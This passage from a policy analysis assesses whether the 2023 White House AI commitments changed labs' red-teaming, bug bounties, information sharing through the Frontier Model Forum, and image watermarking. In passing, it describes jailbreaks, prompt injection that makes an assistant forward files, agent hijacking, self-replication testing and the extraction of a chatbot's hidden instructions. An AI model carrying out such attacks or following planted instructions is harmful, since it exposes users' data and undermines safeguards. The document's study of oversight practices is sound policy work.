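| Google | Research in 2022, AI red team by July 2023 | None documented | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Llama 2, over several months | Vendors and contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
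| Microsoft | AI Red Team from 2018 | None documented | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | None documented | None documented | Yes | No | No |

Compliance was highest for the part most labs were already doing and lowest for covering the long list of dangers, which perhaps only OpenAI had done in early 2023. That is the pattern to expect if companies mostly carried on as before.

The marks also overstate how much of the compliance could be new. Of the six labs' 12 marks, eight are for practices with some trace from before the signing: staff testing at every lab except Amazon, outside testing at OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI's coverage of the listed dangers. This counts Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, which its staff ran, and Google's July report as evidence of staff testing. The four marks that might reflect a change after July 2023 are Amazon's for staff testing, Google's for outside testing, and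 Anthropic's for outside testing and for coverage. Even these are uncertain. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 document for Anthropic's work with outside biosecurity experts, but we can't tell from the year alone whether that work began before or after July.

Amazon's zero for outside testing looks wrong. Wang and colleagues wrote that they found no evidence of such testing. Elsewhere in the same set of scores, however, they note that Amazon reported using external red-teaming but not its results, citing the company's 2024 report on its Nova models. A later edition of that report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), names four outside testers and describes what each did. If Amazon gets the mark, five of the six labs have it, and only Microsoft does not.

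The scores for the listed dangers are better evidence, because the gaps fall in the same places. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not shown that they tested for self-replication. Amazon, Google and Meta had not shown that they tested what happens when a model is connected to tools and other systems. Wang and colleagues cited no other gaps when they withheld the mark from these four labs. All four could show some work on the dangers that customers, journalists and regulators were already asking about, such as harmful content. Customers are unlikely to cancel a contract because a supplier didn't test for self-replication. So the pledge usually failed to get companies to run tests that they had little reason of their own to run.

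The four labs have a possible defense. The July text covers only models more powerful than the frontier of the time, and Microsoft's flagship in the study, Phi-4, is a small model that arguably never fell within scope. A company may also have tested for self-replication without publishing anything about it. The study didn't score every company equally strictly, either. Anthropic earned its mark for tests covering national security, weapons, and trust and safety. The stated reason mentions neither tools nor self-replication, although the company had reported self-replication evaluations elsewhere. These points make the count of two out of six less precise, but they don't explain why the same two dangers were repeatedly missing.

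### What the labs added after signing

A year after the announcement, all six leading labs told MIT Technology Review that both insiders and outsiders tested their models. Five months later, Wang and colleagues reached a less favourable result, mainly because they wanted published evidence, while the magazine was reporting what companies said. Microsoft told the magazine that evaluators from NewsGuard, an organisation that promotes journalistic integrity, had helped it assess the risk of abusive deepfakes from its image tool. Wang and colleagues found evidence that Microsoft was building up its capacity for external testing, but none that made clear that outsiders had red-teamed its models.

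The replies describe several measures that did not exist in July 2023. OpenAI had set up a separate preparedness team to test models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for whether they might persuade people to do harm. Anthropic had let experts at the UK's AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 before its release, and had allowed METR, a research non-profit, an "initial exploration" of how well the model could act on its own. Google had tested Gemini on elections and national security, and Meta had evaluated Llama 3 on weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation. OpenAI had also launched a standing network of outside experts, the first sign that its one-off recruiting was becoming permanent.

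Bommasani wanted to know whether any of this worked. Several companies, for instance, said they had joined with Thorn on child safety but did not specify how their measures reduced the risk. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted independent researchers to have broader access to the models. The magazine still graded the pledge "Good".

The newsletter Transformer was more critical in its coverage of the same anniversary. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the labs' safety work, told it that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test their models for self-replication, though the pledge names it. Meta replied that it did not test for this specifically but did assess models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. That argument is reasonable, since a model would probably need some hacking skill to spread by itself, but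 Meta was also admitting that, a year after signing, it was not running a test that OpenAI had arranged before the pledge existed. Wang and colleagues found the same gap at both companies at the end of 2024.

Self-replication is probably the clearest test we will get of whether the red-teaming pledge changed what companies did, because the pledge names it specifically and at least one signatory had already shown how to test for it. The company that asked for an outside test had done so before the pledge, and two of the companies that were behind apparently did not start testing afterwards. Anthropic is the one lab where the pledge could have made a difference, because its 2022 paper was about harmful conversations and by 2024 it was publishing evaluations of self-replication. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also the labs that worried most openly about this kind of risk, so they probably needed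 the least encouragement.

A company could also score high marks for rushed tests. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a single week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the paper. OpenAI has full marks for red-teaming in the scoring study, which checks whether testing took place and what it covered, but not how long it lasted or whether a bad result could have delayed the launch. The pledge doesn't address test length or launch delays either, so OpenAI could rush its tests and still comply.

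### The pledge, the institutes or the summits?

The most important additions are tests by government institutes, and the pledge is not their most obvious cause. Britain's institute came out of the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and its American counterpart followed Biden's executive order. Before then, companies had no government laboratory set up to test their models. Once the institutes existed, companies that had signed the same pledge behaved differently from one another. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US institute direct access to their models before and after release, but found no such agreement at the other four leading labs by the end of 2024. The pledge did not require one. It asked only for testing by independent experts and work towards sharing information with governments, and the US institute did not yet exist in July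 2023.

METR, which has worked with Anthropic, grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team. That team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before March 2023, so one lab already had this kind of arrangement when the pledge was drafted, and it spread to another.

The case for the pledge is that it made later government action easier. According to Diamond, Bruce Reed expected it to, and the executive order that led to the US institute built on the commitments. A company that had already told the president it would accept outside testers would have found it awkward to refuse an institute. This may have mattered, but it can't be the main explanation, because four of the six labs had no agreement with an institute. The institutes seem to have got the most access from the two companies that were already keenest on outside testing, which is self-selection again.

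Amazon is the company whose practice the commitments most plausibly changed. In its report on the Nova models, it writes that it works with outside red-teamers "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House". This is an unusually direct link between one practice and one pledge, and the practice matches the pledge's wording. ActiveFence, a content-safety company, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. The consultancy Deloitte asked the models 30 questions to find out whether they could help with biological weapons. A chemistry group at Carnegie Mellon University ran tests that included questions about 39 hazardous chemicals. Nemesys Insights, a firm that studies national security risks, gave eight specialists, in two teams and two scenarios, six hours to plan the acquisition and use of radioactive material.

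The record of what Amazon did before July 2023 is missing, so no firm conclusion is possible. Amazon says its current outside testers are in line with its commitment, but it doesn't say that it had none earlier. It also says it chose these partners partly for their red-teaming work with other AI developers, so by 2024 a newcomer could buy such testing from a small existing market. Amazon was launching its own family of models to compete with GPT-4 and Claude, and would have had reason to test as its rivals did even without the commitment. Even so, Amazon had the least to show beforehand, adopted something close to the text of the commitments, and named that text as a reason, a combination that none of the other five labs offers.

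The May 2024 Seoul summit influenced Amazon's later testing more than the 2023 White House commitments did. In Seoul, Amazon and other companies promised to publish frameworks that define how much risk is too much and what they will do about it. The 2023 commitments set no such threshold. In its newer safety reports, Amazon measures each model against the thresholds in its Frontier Model Safety Framework.

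### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

Those newer reports show outside testing growing in some areas, while other areas are still tested in-house. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (January 2026) describes a study with nearly 800 participants, for which Amazon again worked with Nemesys Insights. The study measured how much the model helped people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Overall the model stayed below Amazon's threshold, but it gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon then added filters and monitoring on that subject and published both the finding and the fix, which companies rarely do.

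The study had about a hundred times as many participants as the 2024 exercise had specialists, although they did a somewhat different job. The pledge did not change in between, so the growth more likely came from more capable models and a framework with thresholds to measure against.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, Amazon's own security teams did the hands-on testing of Nova Premier, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). They tried to get the model to write malware that would escape detection and to find known flaws in old versions of open-source software. The same teams then concluded that it met the company's requirements. Amazon has plenty of people who understand hacking, and the conclusion may well be right. But two years after the company promised to draw on independent experts, its own staff were still judging one of the main dangers on the pledge's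 list.

The outsiders' independence is another problem. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that companies often reward consulted experts with publicity, free use of the model or job opportunities, and that much of the routine work is moving to outside vendors, often overseas. Experts who hope for more access have a reason to soften their criticism. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that external assessments would eventually need "teeth". In the arrangements described here, the company decides which outsiders to let in and, except where it shares results with a government, how much of their work the public can read.

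At the end of 2024, Microsoft was the only leading lab without clear evidence of outside testing, but it has since moved towards it. By mid-2026, it had announced an External Red Team Alliance, which it describes as an extension of its AI Red Team, and was funding researchers on six continents to develop new safety assessments. Microsoft said that harms vary between languages and regions, and that finding them requires people from outside the company. It funds the work through unrestricted gifts, which probably give researchers more freedom than a contract would. However, developing assessments is not the same as testing Microsoft's models before release, which the company promised in 2023.

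## Did the pledge change what bug bounties pay for?

When a company red-teams a model, it chooses which outsiders get to test it. A bug bounty is open to anyone who follows the published rules, and the company pays for the flaws they find. The signatories promised to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI. Some of them already ran large bounties for ordinary software flaws, so the question is whether they began to pay for anything new, especially reports that a model gives dangerous answers.

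### Why security bounties leave out dangerous answers

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a list of the products people may attack, the kinds of flaw it pays for and the rewards. A researcher reports a flaw privately, and the company checks it, fixes it and pays according to how serious it is. OpenAI's rules, published through Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounties for others, are typical. OpenAI credits the first person whose report leads to a code or configuration change. Researchers must keep the details secret until OpenAI lets them publish, which it aims to do within 90 days. In return, OpenAI offers "safe harbor", essentially a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.

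Suppose a researcher finds she can read strangers' conversations with a chatbot by changing a number in a web address. An engineer can repair that in an afternoon and check that the trick no longer works. Now suppose another researcher persuades the same chatbot to explain how to make a poison. There is no faulty line of code to repair, and although the company can train the model to refuse the request, somebody may get the same answer the next day by rewording it. The model may also give the answer only one time in ten, so the company would need many attempts to confirm the report.

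OpenAI pays for the first discovery but not the second. It writes in its rules that safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It does not pay for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), or for getting the model to explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. Researchers can report such problems on a separate form, and OpenAI may reward academic work on model safety "in some very limited cases".

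This is a good reason to expect slow repairs but a weaker reason not to pay for reports, since a company can want to know about a problem it can't fix quickly. The practical difficulties also have partial solutions. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that anyone reporting a bad output state how often it appears across relevant prompts, which would help companies decide which reports to handle first.

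### Two ways to keep the pledge

The White House text let companies either set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Only the first option mentions unsafe behaviour. A company with a security bounty could therefore keep its promise by adding its chatbot to the list of eligible products and paying for reports of leaked conversations and broken logins, without paying for reports of dangerous answers.

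Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2024 that a bounty that excludes many of the problems with models still "arguably complies". It is unclear who asked for the easier option during the negotiations, but it suited any company that already ran a security bounty.

### Bounties before July 2023

Google and Microsoft had big programmes before the White House talks began. Google paid more than $12 million in 2022 to researchers who tested its products (Google, 2023). By October 2022, Microsoft had published a yearly review of its bounties, listing $13.7 million in rewards. Wang and colleagues found that Meta had an existing bounty for privacy and security flaws that includes its language models, but the page they cite is undated, so it is unclear whether Meta added the models before or after it signed.

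OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, the month before the talks began, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. The announcement invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and does not mention dangerous answers. On the same day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported that the programme did not cover problems with the models themselves, and quoted OpenAI's explanation that these "do not fit well within a bug bounty program". Transformer reported the same exclusion in July 2024, and OpenAI's rules still contained that explanation in November 2025. OpenAI's main bounty therefore kept excluding unsafe behaviour, which the pledge OpenAI signed gives as an example of what to reward.

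Microsoft may also have moved before the talks. On 24 April 2023, WinBuzzer (2023) reported that Microsoft had opened a bounty for its chatbot, Bing Chat, under its existing bounty terms. The eligible flaws included ways to get past a login or extract information, which are standard problems in any online service. This report is weaker evidence than OpenAI's announcement because it doesn't come from the company itself. If it is right, both companies had put an AI product into a bounty before the White House asked them to, which is all the easier option requires.

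### October 2023

Two of the first signatories announced new AI bounties about three months after signing. On 12 October, Microsoft (2023) launched one with rewards of up to $15,000. It initially covered Bing Chat, the Bing image generator and the versions of Bing built into Microsoft's browser and the Skype app. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*, the top reward was for a well-documented report of a critical flaw. A poor report of a less serious but still important flaw earned $2,000, and flaws that Microsoft rated moderate or low earned nothing.

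The new programme went beyond what WinBuzzer had described in April. It had separate AI-specific categories for manipulating the model, manipulating its responses and extracting confidential information through them. It also covered attempts to bypass Bing's rules or make it reveal its hidden instructions.

Microsoft's AI bug bounty programme was not obviously a response to the pledge. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* (2023), Lynn Miyashita of Microsoft's security response team attributes the programme to investments and lessons of "the last few months", including an AI security research challenge and an update to how the company ranks the severity of AI flaws. At least in that explanation, she gives internal reasons and does not credit the White House.

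Google explicitly credited the White House commitments when it announced on 26 October that it was extending its existing bug bounty to flaws specific to its AI. It called the extension one of the most important developments in how it was implementing the commitments. Google also wrote that it wanted to foster "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", a phrase borrowed from the pledge's heading. A second Google post that day, *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023), gave a more general reason, that outside researchers often discover the biggest vulnerabilities.

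Google credited the bounty pledge for a specific change to its bug bounty programme, and its earlier programme is on record. This is the most direct evidence that the pledge influenced a company. The change went slightly further than the July text required, because the scope clause left out PaLM 2, the model behind Google's chatbot. Google apparently treated the pledge as covering its AI products in general.

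But Google would probably have done something similar anyway. It already paid people to find flaws in its products, it was putting generative AI into more of them, and its two main rivals had opened bounties for their chatbots. It also based the list of eligible attacks on the work of its own AI red team. The pledge may have brought the announcement forward by some months, or persuaded Google to write separate rules for AI instead of relying on its general ones. Google's rewards ran from $100 to $31,337, according to TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*, so its top advertised reward was about twice Microsoft's.

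### Jailbreaks and misuse

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2024 was that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta kept to the wording of the pledge but left out jailbreaks and attempts to get a model to help with misuse. Yet Help Net Security's *Google expands bug bounty program to cover AI-related threats* (2023) lists malicious prompts among the attacks Google had in mind, and Microsoft was paying people who got around Bing's rules. A malicious prompt can be an ordinary security flaw. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI assistant forward the victim's files to a stranger, the assistant has leaked data, which a security team knows how to judge. But a user who talks a chatbot into giving him a recipe for nerve agent has not broken into anything. Companies were more willing to pay for reports of attacks on their customers than for evidence that a customer could use the model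 to hurt someone else.

Anthropic did pay people to find safety flaws. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 announcement in which it expanded an invitation-only model safety bounty to cover universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects at once. This is close to the pledge's description of rewarding people who disclose unsafe behaviour. Because the bounty already existed, the 2024 date does not establish when Anthropic began paying for safety flaws. Requiring invitations also limits who can take part, although it makes it easier to let testers do things the company normally forbids.

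| Company | AI products in a bounty | Paid for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From April 2023 | Not in its public bounties; private campaigns by March 2026 |
| Microsoft | Reportedly from April 2023; AI-specific flaws from October 2023 | No, according to Stein-Perlman in 2024 |
| Google | AI-specific flaws from October 2023 | No, according to Stein-Perlman in 2024 |
| Meta | Yes, start date unclear | No, according to Stein-Perlman in 2024 |
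| Anthropic | By 2024 | Yes, by invitation |
| Amazon | Yes, start date unclear | Unclear |

Wang and colleagues' scoring study gave OpenAI full marks for bounties, partly because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". But the April 2023 announcement they cite launched the programme and did not extend it to model issues. One mark out of two seems fairer, because the bounty did cover ChatGPT's security. That would lower OpenAI's overall score to 80%, level with Anthropic's. The announcement is also older than the pledge, so even that one mark is for something OpenAI was already doing.

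Eight of the 16 signatories scored zero on bounties, but five of them had something related. Apple and Salesforce had bounties that did not clearly cover their AI models, and Palantir had bounties that did not mention AI. Cohere had an invitation-only programme but published too little about it to earn a mark. Scale AI ran a contest with prizes for writing exam questions hard enough to test advanced models, but it did not reward people for reporting flaws. The researchers found no relevant evidence for IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI. Four of the eight took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which a generous reader might count as a contest under the pledge. But it was a single event, and the pledge more naturally refers to something a company sets up for its own systems.

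Of the July signatories, Inflection had the least in place. Wang and colleagues found that it had no bug bounty and had set up a closed pilot, inviting security researchers to look for flaws. Their source, a 2023 policy document, doesn't show whether the pilot began before or after July. Inflection could not take the easier option of extending an existing bounty, so it is one of the few companies for which the pledge plainly called for something new.

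### What researchers risk by reporting

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward does little good if researchers are afraid to look for flaws. Wang and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that company policies on AI bounties and on the protection of outside researchers were unclear and uneven. Without a safe harbour, researchers may worry about legal reprisals for testing a model, so the policies suppress the reports that the pledge was supposed to encourage. Wang and colleagues say their own low scores for bounties agree with this finding. The agreement is not fully independent, since two of the scoring study's four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the safe harbour paper.

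The problem is worst for jailbreaks. A researcher testing whether a model will help with a bioweapon has to ask it for that help, which the company's terms of use usually forbid. Adam Gleave points out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that protection may not clearly apply either, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several developers, so labs are more likely to listen to him than to most researchers. Even so, he reports that labs dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

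OpenAI's rules are better than this on one point, because they extend safe harbour to research on model problems, even though such research earns no bounty. But the protection applies only to people who follow the policy, which seems to include its confidentiality rule. A researcher who thinks the public should hear about a dangerous jailbreak may have to choose between publishing and staying protected. Cohere, which scored zero on bounties, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks on its system, according to Wang and colleagues. For a researcher who mainly needs permission, that could be more useful than a bounty. The pledge covered rewards and did not mention legal protection, so companies could keep it while their terms of use discouraged the same research.

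### Bounties in 2025 and 2026

Two years after the first companies signed, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that vendors still differed widely in whether and how they acknowledged flaws specific to AI. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, 2026) sorted 264 vendors into those that explicitly accept reports of AI flaws, those that do not mention them, and those that exclude them or offer no way to report them. Most AI vendors never signed the commitments, so this variation is weak evidence about the signatories, but it does suggest that the pledge did not set a standard that the rest of the industry followed.

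The biggest recent change at a signatory came on 25 March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security programme. It pays for problems that cause real harm even if they do not count as security flaws. Most of the examples involve agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf by browsing the web or using other software. A researcher can earn a reward by showing that text planted by an attacker hijacks someone's agent at least half the time. That threshold lets a company check unpredictable behaviour much as it would check a software bug.

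Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI instead runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as GPT-5 answering questions about biological weapons, and researchers have to apply to take part. It will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "discrete remediation steps". OpenAI applied much the same test in 2023, when it refused to pay for model problems because they were not discrete bugs, but it now accepts that some unsafe behaviour passes the test.

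OpenAI says it started the new programme because the ways people can misuse AI are changing, and does not mention the White House. The omission alone is weak evidence that the pledge did not prompt the programme, since the administration that negotiated the commitments had left office. The timing is stronger evidence. OpenAI opened its public safety bounty 32 months after promising to reward reports of flaws, but soon after it began selling agents that could do damage on their own.

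On including AI products in security bounties, the pledge therefore mostly wrote down what companies already did. That was certainly true at OpenAI and probably at Microsoft, and Google's separate rules for AI are the most likely exception. Rewards for finding unsafe AI behaviour were newer, but the companies that offered them did so late, to invited testers or for a limited set of harms. Google, Microsoft and Meta could keep the pledge without offering them.

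## Did the pledges start information sharing, watermarking or public reporting?

The evidence that a pledge started something new is strongest for information sharing. Five days after signing, four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, and at least one of them had already included the plan in its own list of promises. The evidence is weaker for watermarking. Google and Microsoft had announced labels for AI images two months before they signed, although Amazon later credited the White House for the watermark in its new image generator. The evidence is weakest for public reporting, because OpenAI and Meta were already publishing detailed reports on their models and there is little sign that reports became more detailed after the signing.

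The evidence for a new practice is therefore strongest for the pledge that scored lowest of the three in the study by Wang and colleagues. A high score may only mean that a pledge required little of companies.

### Who planned the Frontier Model Forum, and when

The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Their one definite promise in this commitment was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. Under the White House text, such a forum "can" also pass on information about new threats, so a company could keep the promise by joining a body whose members never shared that information.

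Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, but the plan is at least a week older. Microsoft (2023) listed its own commitments in a file dated 19 July, including a promise to take part in "a focused forum" on standards for evaluating new safety and security problems. It named Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI as partners, and said the four would work with the White House and other federal agencies to "identify or establish" the forum. So the four companies had agreed on the idea before they signed the pledges, but apparently had not decided whether to create a new body or use an existing one.

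The talks with the White House had been running for about two months by then, and it is unclear whether officials asked for a forum or the four companies wanted one and got it into the text. The Forum had no charter, funding or advisory board at its launch, which suggests the idea was recent. Zakrzewski and Tiku reported in *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up* that OpenAI's spokeswoman called it "an initial launch". Companies that had been planning such a body since before the talks would probably have had more to announce.

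The founders also borrowed wording from the commitments for the Forum's aims. One aim is to support work on "climate change mitigation and adaptation, early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats", copied word for word from the eighth pledge. Another repeats that pledge's phrase about helping people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology". The Forum's definition of a frontier model, one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, closely follows the July scope clause. Yet the companies' joint announcement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), never mentions the commitments and credits the US government only in a list with the British government, the European Union, the G7 and others.

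The evidence on whether companies credit the commitments is mixed. The Forum's aims copy wording from the commitments, so whoever drafted the aims was working from that text. This is better evidence than a polite acknowledgement would have been.

### Would the Forum have existed anyway?

The companies had other reasons to form a joint body. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*, Confino (2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation that would help craft new regulations. Zakrzewski and Tiku pointed out that technology companies had done something similar before, when social media companies set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to share information about terrorist threats on their services. Consumer advocates complained that self-regulatory bodies distract lawmakers from passing laws, and in the summer of 2023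 Congress was beginning to discuss an AI law.

Google and Microsoft also already belonged to a suitable body, as founding members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit created in 2016 to develop best practices for the responsible use of AI. Amazon, Facebook and IBM were founders as well, according to MIT Technology Review. All five companies could arguably have kept the promise to "establish or join" a forum by pointing to the Partnership. So the pledge alone did not oblige Google and Microsoft to create the Frontier Model Forum, and they presumably saw some further benefit in a smaller group that could take part when governments wrote the rules.

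Three of the seven companies that signed the July pledge, Amazon, Inflection and Meta, did not join the Forum at its launch. Meta's absence stood out because it had just released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and some Forum members were sceptical of that approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on a podcast that he did not object to Llama 2 itself but was "very concerned about where it's going". Amazon and Meta joined ten months later, in the month of the Seoul summit, but Inflection never did.

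Comparing signatories with other companies does not help much here. All six Forum members at the end of 2024 had signed the commitments. We would expect this if the pledge mattered, but the founders also wrote the membership rules, which admit only companies that develop and deploy frontier models, and few non-signatories would have qualified.

The pledge may have helped by making cooperation legally safer. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, so companies that exchange information about unreleased products risk legal trouble. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease this worry and allow closer technical cooperation. If they were right, the endorsement gave political cover to four companies that already wanted to talk to one another. This is a plausible way for the pledge to have changed what companies did, though none of the four gave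 it as a reason in the announcement.

I think the negotiations most likely led companies that were already willing to cooperate to form a particular industry group at a particular time. Without the negotiations, the same companies might well have formed a group in 2023 or 2024, since regulation was coming either way, but they would have had less reason to do it that week or to give it those aims.

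### What has the Forum shared?

It is much harder to show that the Forum led its members to share anything sensitive. Wang and colleagues scored information sharing on four indicators:

| What the company had to show | Signatories that earned the mark |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum on AI safety standards | 16 of 16 |
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
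| It shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

The 16 marks in the first row come from the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, which a later executive order made possible. The researchers did not count the consortium as a forum for sharing information on risks, because it was unclear whether members shared such information there.

The marks for sharing information with other companies are also weaker evidence than they appear. Amazon and Anthropic earned theirs for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, which "facilitates information-sharing among companies", so a member that shared nothing would get the same mark. The researchers had no record of any particular warning passing from one company to another, and they probably could not have had one, since such exchanges would be confidential.

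The two marks for sharing information with government went to OpenAI and Anthropic, for agreements that let the US institute test their models. The researchers did not count selling AI systems to the government, testifying to Congress or answering an investigation. Testing probably gives officials better information than a briefing would, because they can look for risks that the company missed or would rather not mention. However, the other four leading labs had made the same promise without signing such an agreement, so the agreements are better evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to do than of the pledge's effect on companies.

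The Forum's public output has mostly been guidance. It published technical reports, partly to help members comply with voluntary commitments, but Wang and colleagues link those reports mainly to the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. According to the Longterm Wiki, a weaker source than the Forum's own publications, the Forum took over the AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants, in June 2025 after the Meridian Institute closed.

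Bommasani told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that working with a non-profit the companies fund themselves might not be in the spirit of the commitments. He also said competitors could use it to share safety information they would normally keep to themselves, even if the public learned nothing. The magazine graded the pledge "More work is needed" and could not tell how much of the advertised effort was "window dressing". The pledge probably contributed to the non-profit's creation, but outsiders cannot tell whether the non-profit has made anyone safer.

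### Who was labelling AI images before July 2023?

Companies have two main ways to mark an AI image. They can attach metadata recording how the image was made, and sign it cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. *Together*, an article on the provenance of digital media, compares the signature to a wax seal on an envelope. They can also hide a signal in the pixels. Metadata holds more detail, but people often lose it by accident when they edit a file, and anyone can remove it on purpose. A signal in the pixels is harder to remove, but it takes special software to find.

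The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, produces the main standard for signed metadata, and the marks are called Content Credentials. Microsoft co-founded the coalition and an earlier provenance project called Project Origin, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator will soon tag images and videos* (2023), published two months before Microsoft signed the commitments. Adobe, which signed in September, had already formed the Content Authenticity Initiative, a wider group that promotes the same kind of labelling. Both companies were therefore interested in provenance before they made their pledges.

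In May 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the company's annual developer conference that Google was building its models "to include watermarking and other techniques from the start" and would put metadata in every image its AI generated, according to IPTC (2023), the news industry body behind a widely used photo metadata standard. Google repeated the promise about its own images in *Get helpful context with About this image*, and said that other publishers would be able to add similar markup for its search engine to display. On 23 May, Microsoft announced that Bing Image Creator and Designer would sign their images using the C2PA method. IPTC (2023) noted in a second post that this went further than Google's plan, because software could verify who had added the label and when.

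Those announcements came in the month the White House talks began, and Google and Microsoft both took part, so the dates alone cannot rule out some influence from officials. But Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and Shutterstock, which sells stock pictures, announced labels the day after Google did, and neither signed the commitments. Public alarm about fake pictures is a simpler explanation than the talks, because it affected companies both inside and outside them. Microsoft had also begun working on the standard before the talks.

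In the labelling pledge, companies promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". Google and Microsoft had just announced these methods, so for them the pledge seems to have written down existing plans. The promise covered only systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so a company without a watermark had no deadline for finishing one, and image generators already on the market were exempt.

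### What followed the signing

Google launched SynthID, its hidden watermark, on 29 August 2023, less than six weeks after it signed. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) describes two neural networks that Google trained together. One alters an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the other scans an image and classifies the watermark as present, absent or possibly present. Google designed the watermark to survive filters, colour changes and file compression. It acknowledged that extreme editing could defeat the watermark, and it published no error rates with the announcement. At first, only a limited number of cloud customers using Google's Imagen model could try SynthID.

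A watermarking system takes longer than six weeks to build and train, so most of the work must predate the signing. Gowal and Kohli also did not mention the commitments, though it would have been easy to do so at the time. MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind has launched a watermarking tool for AI generated images* (2023) mentioned the launch alongside both the July promise and Pichai's promise in May, and called Google the first big technology company to launch such a tool publicly.

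Microsoft delivered what it had announced in May. At its 2023 Surface event, it said all AI images in Bing would carry Content Credentials, including the time and date they were created, according to MSPoweruser's *With content credentials feature on Bing, Microsoft will slap identifiers* (2023).

Amazon is the one company that credited the White House commitments for a specific watermark. On 29 November 2023, it introduced Titan Image Generator, a model for businesses that puts an invisible watermark in every picture by default. SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out new Titan AI models for image and text generation* (2023) quotes Swami Sivasubramanian, a vice president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, saying the watermark was there "to build on our commitments we made at the White House". Another AWS executive, Vasi Philomin, told The Verge much the same, according to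 ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients*. When AWS made the generator widely available, it added a way for other software to check an image for the watermark, according to its post *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*. Companies had also pledged to provide tools for detecting their own content.

Amazon's credit to the commitments is some evidence that they mattered, because it ties a particular feature to a particular promise. On the day of the signing, Amazon said the commitments built on its existing approach, and four months later it said its watermark built on the commitments. However, there is no earlier version of Titan Image Generator without a watermark for comparison. Google and Microsoft were already marking their images and selling to the same business customers, so a new image generator without a watermark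 would have looked careless. The pledge may have led Amazon to decide on a watermark, but it was also under pressure from competitors to add one.

In February 2024, Google joined C2PA's steering committee, where Microsoft and Adobe already sat, and said it would put SynthID watermarks in all images from its new Gemini tools, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech's watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024). Meta and OpenAI announced labels for their AI images the same month. In September 2024, Amazon added C2PA metadata to Titan's images, recording the model, the platform and the type of task, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). Of the eight signatories that make images or sound, all but Apple and Stability AI sat on the C2PA steering committee by the end of that year.

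### Elections, laws and the cost of a watermark

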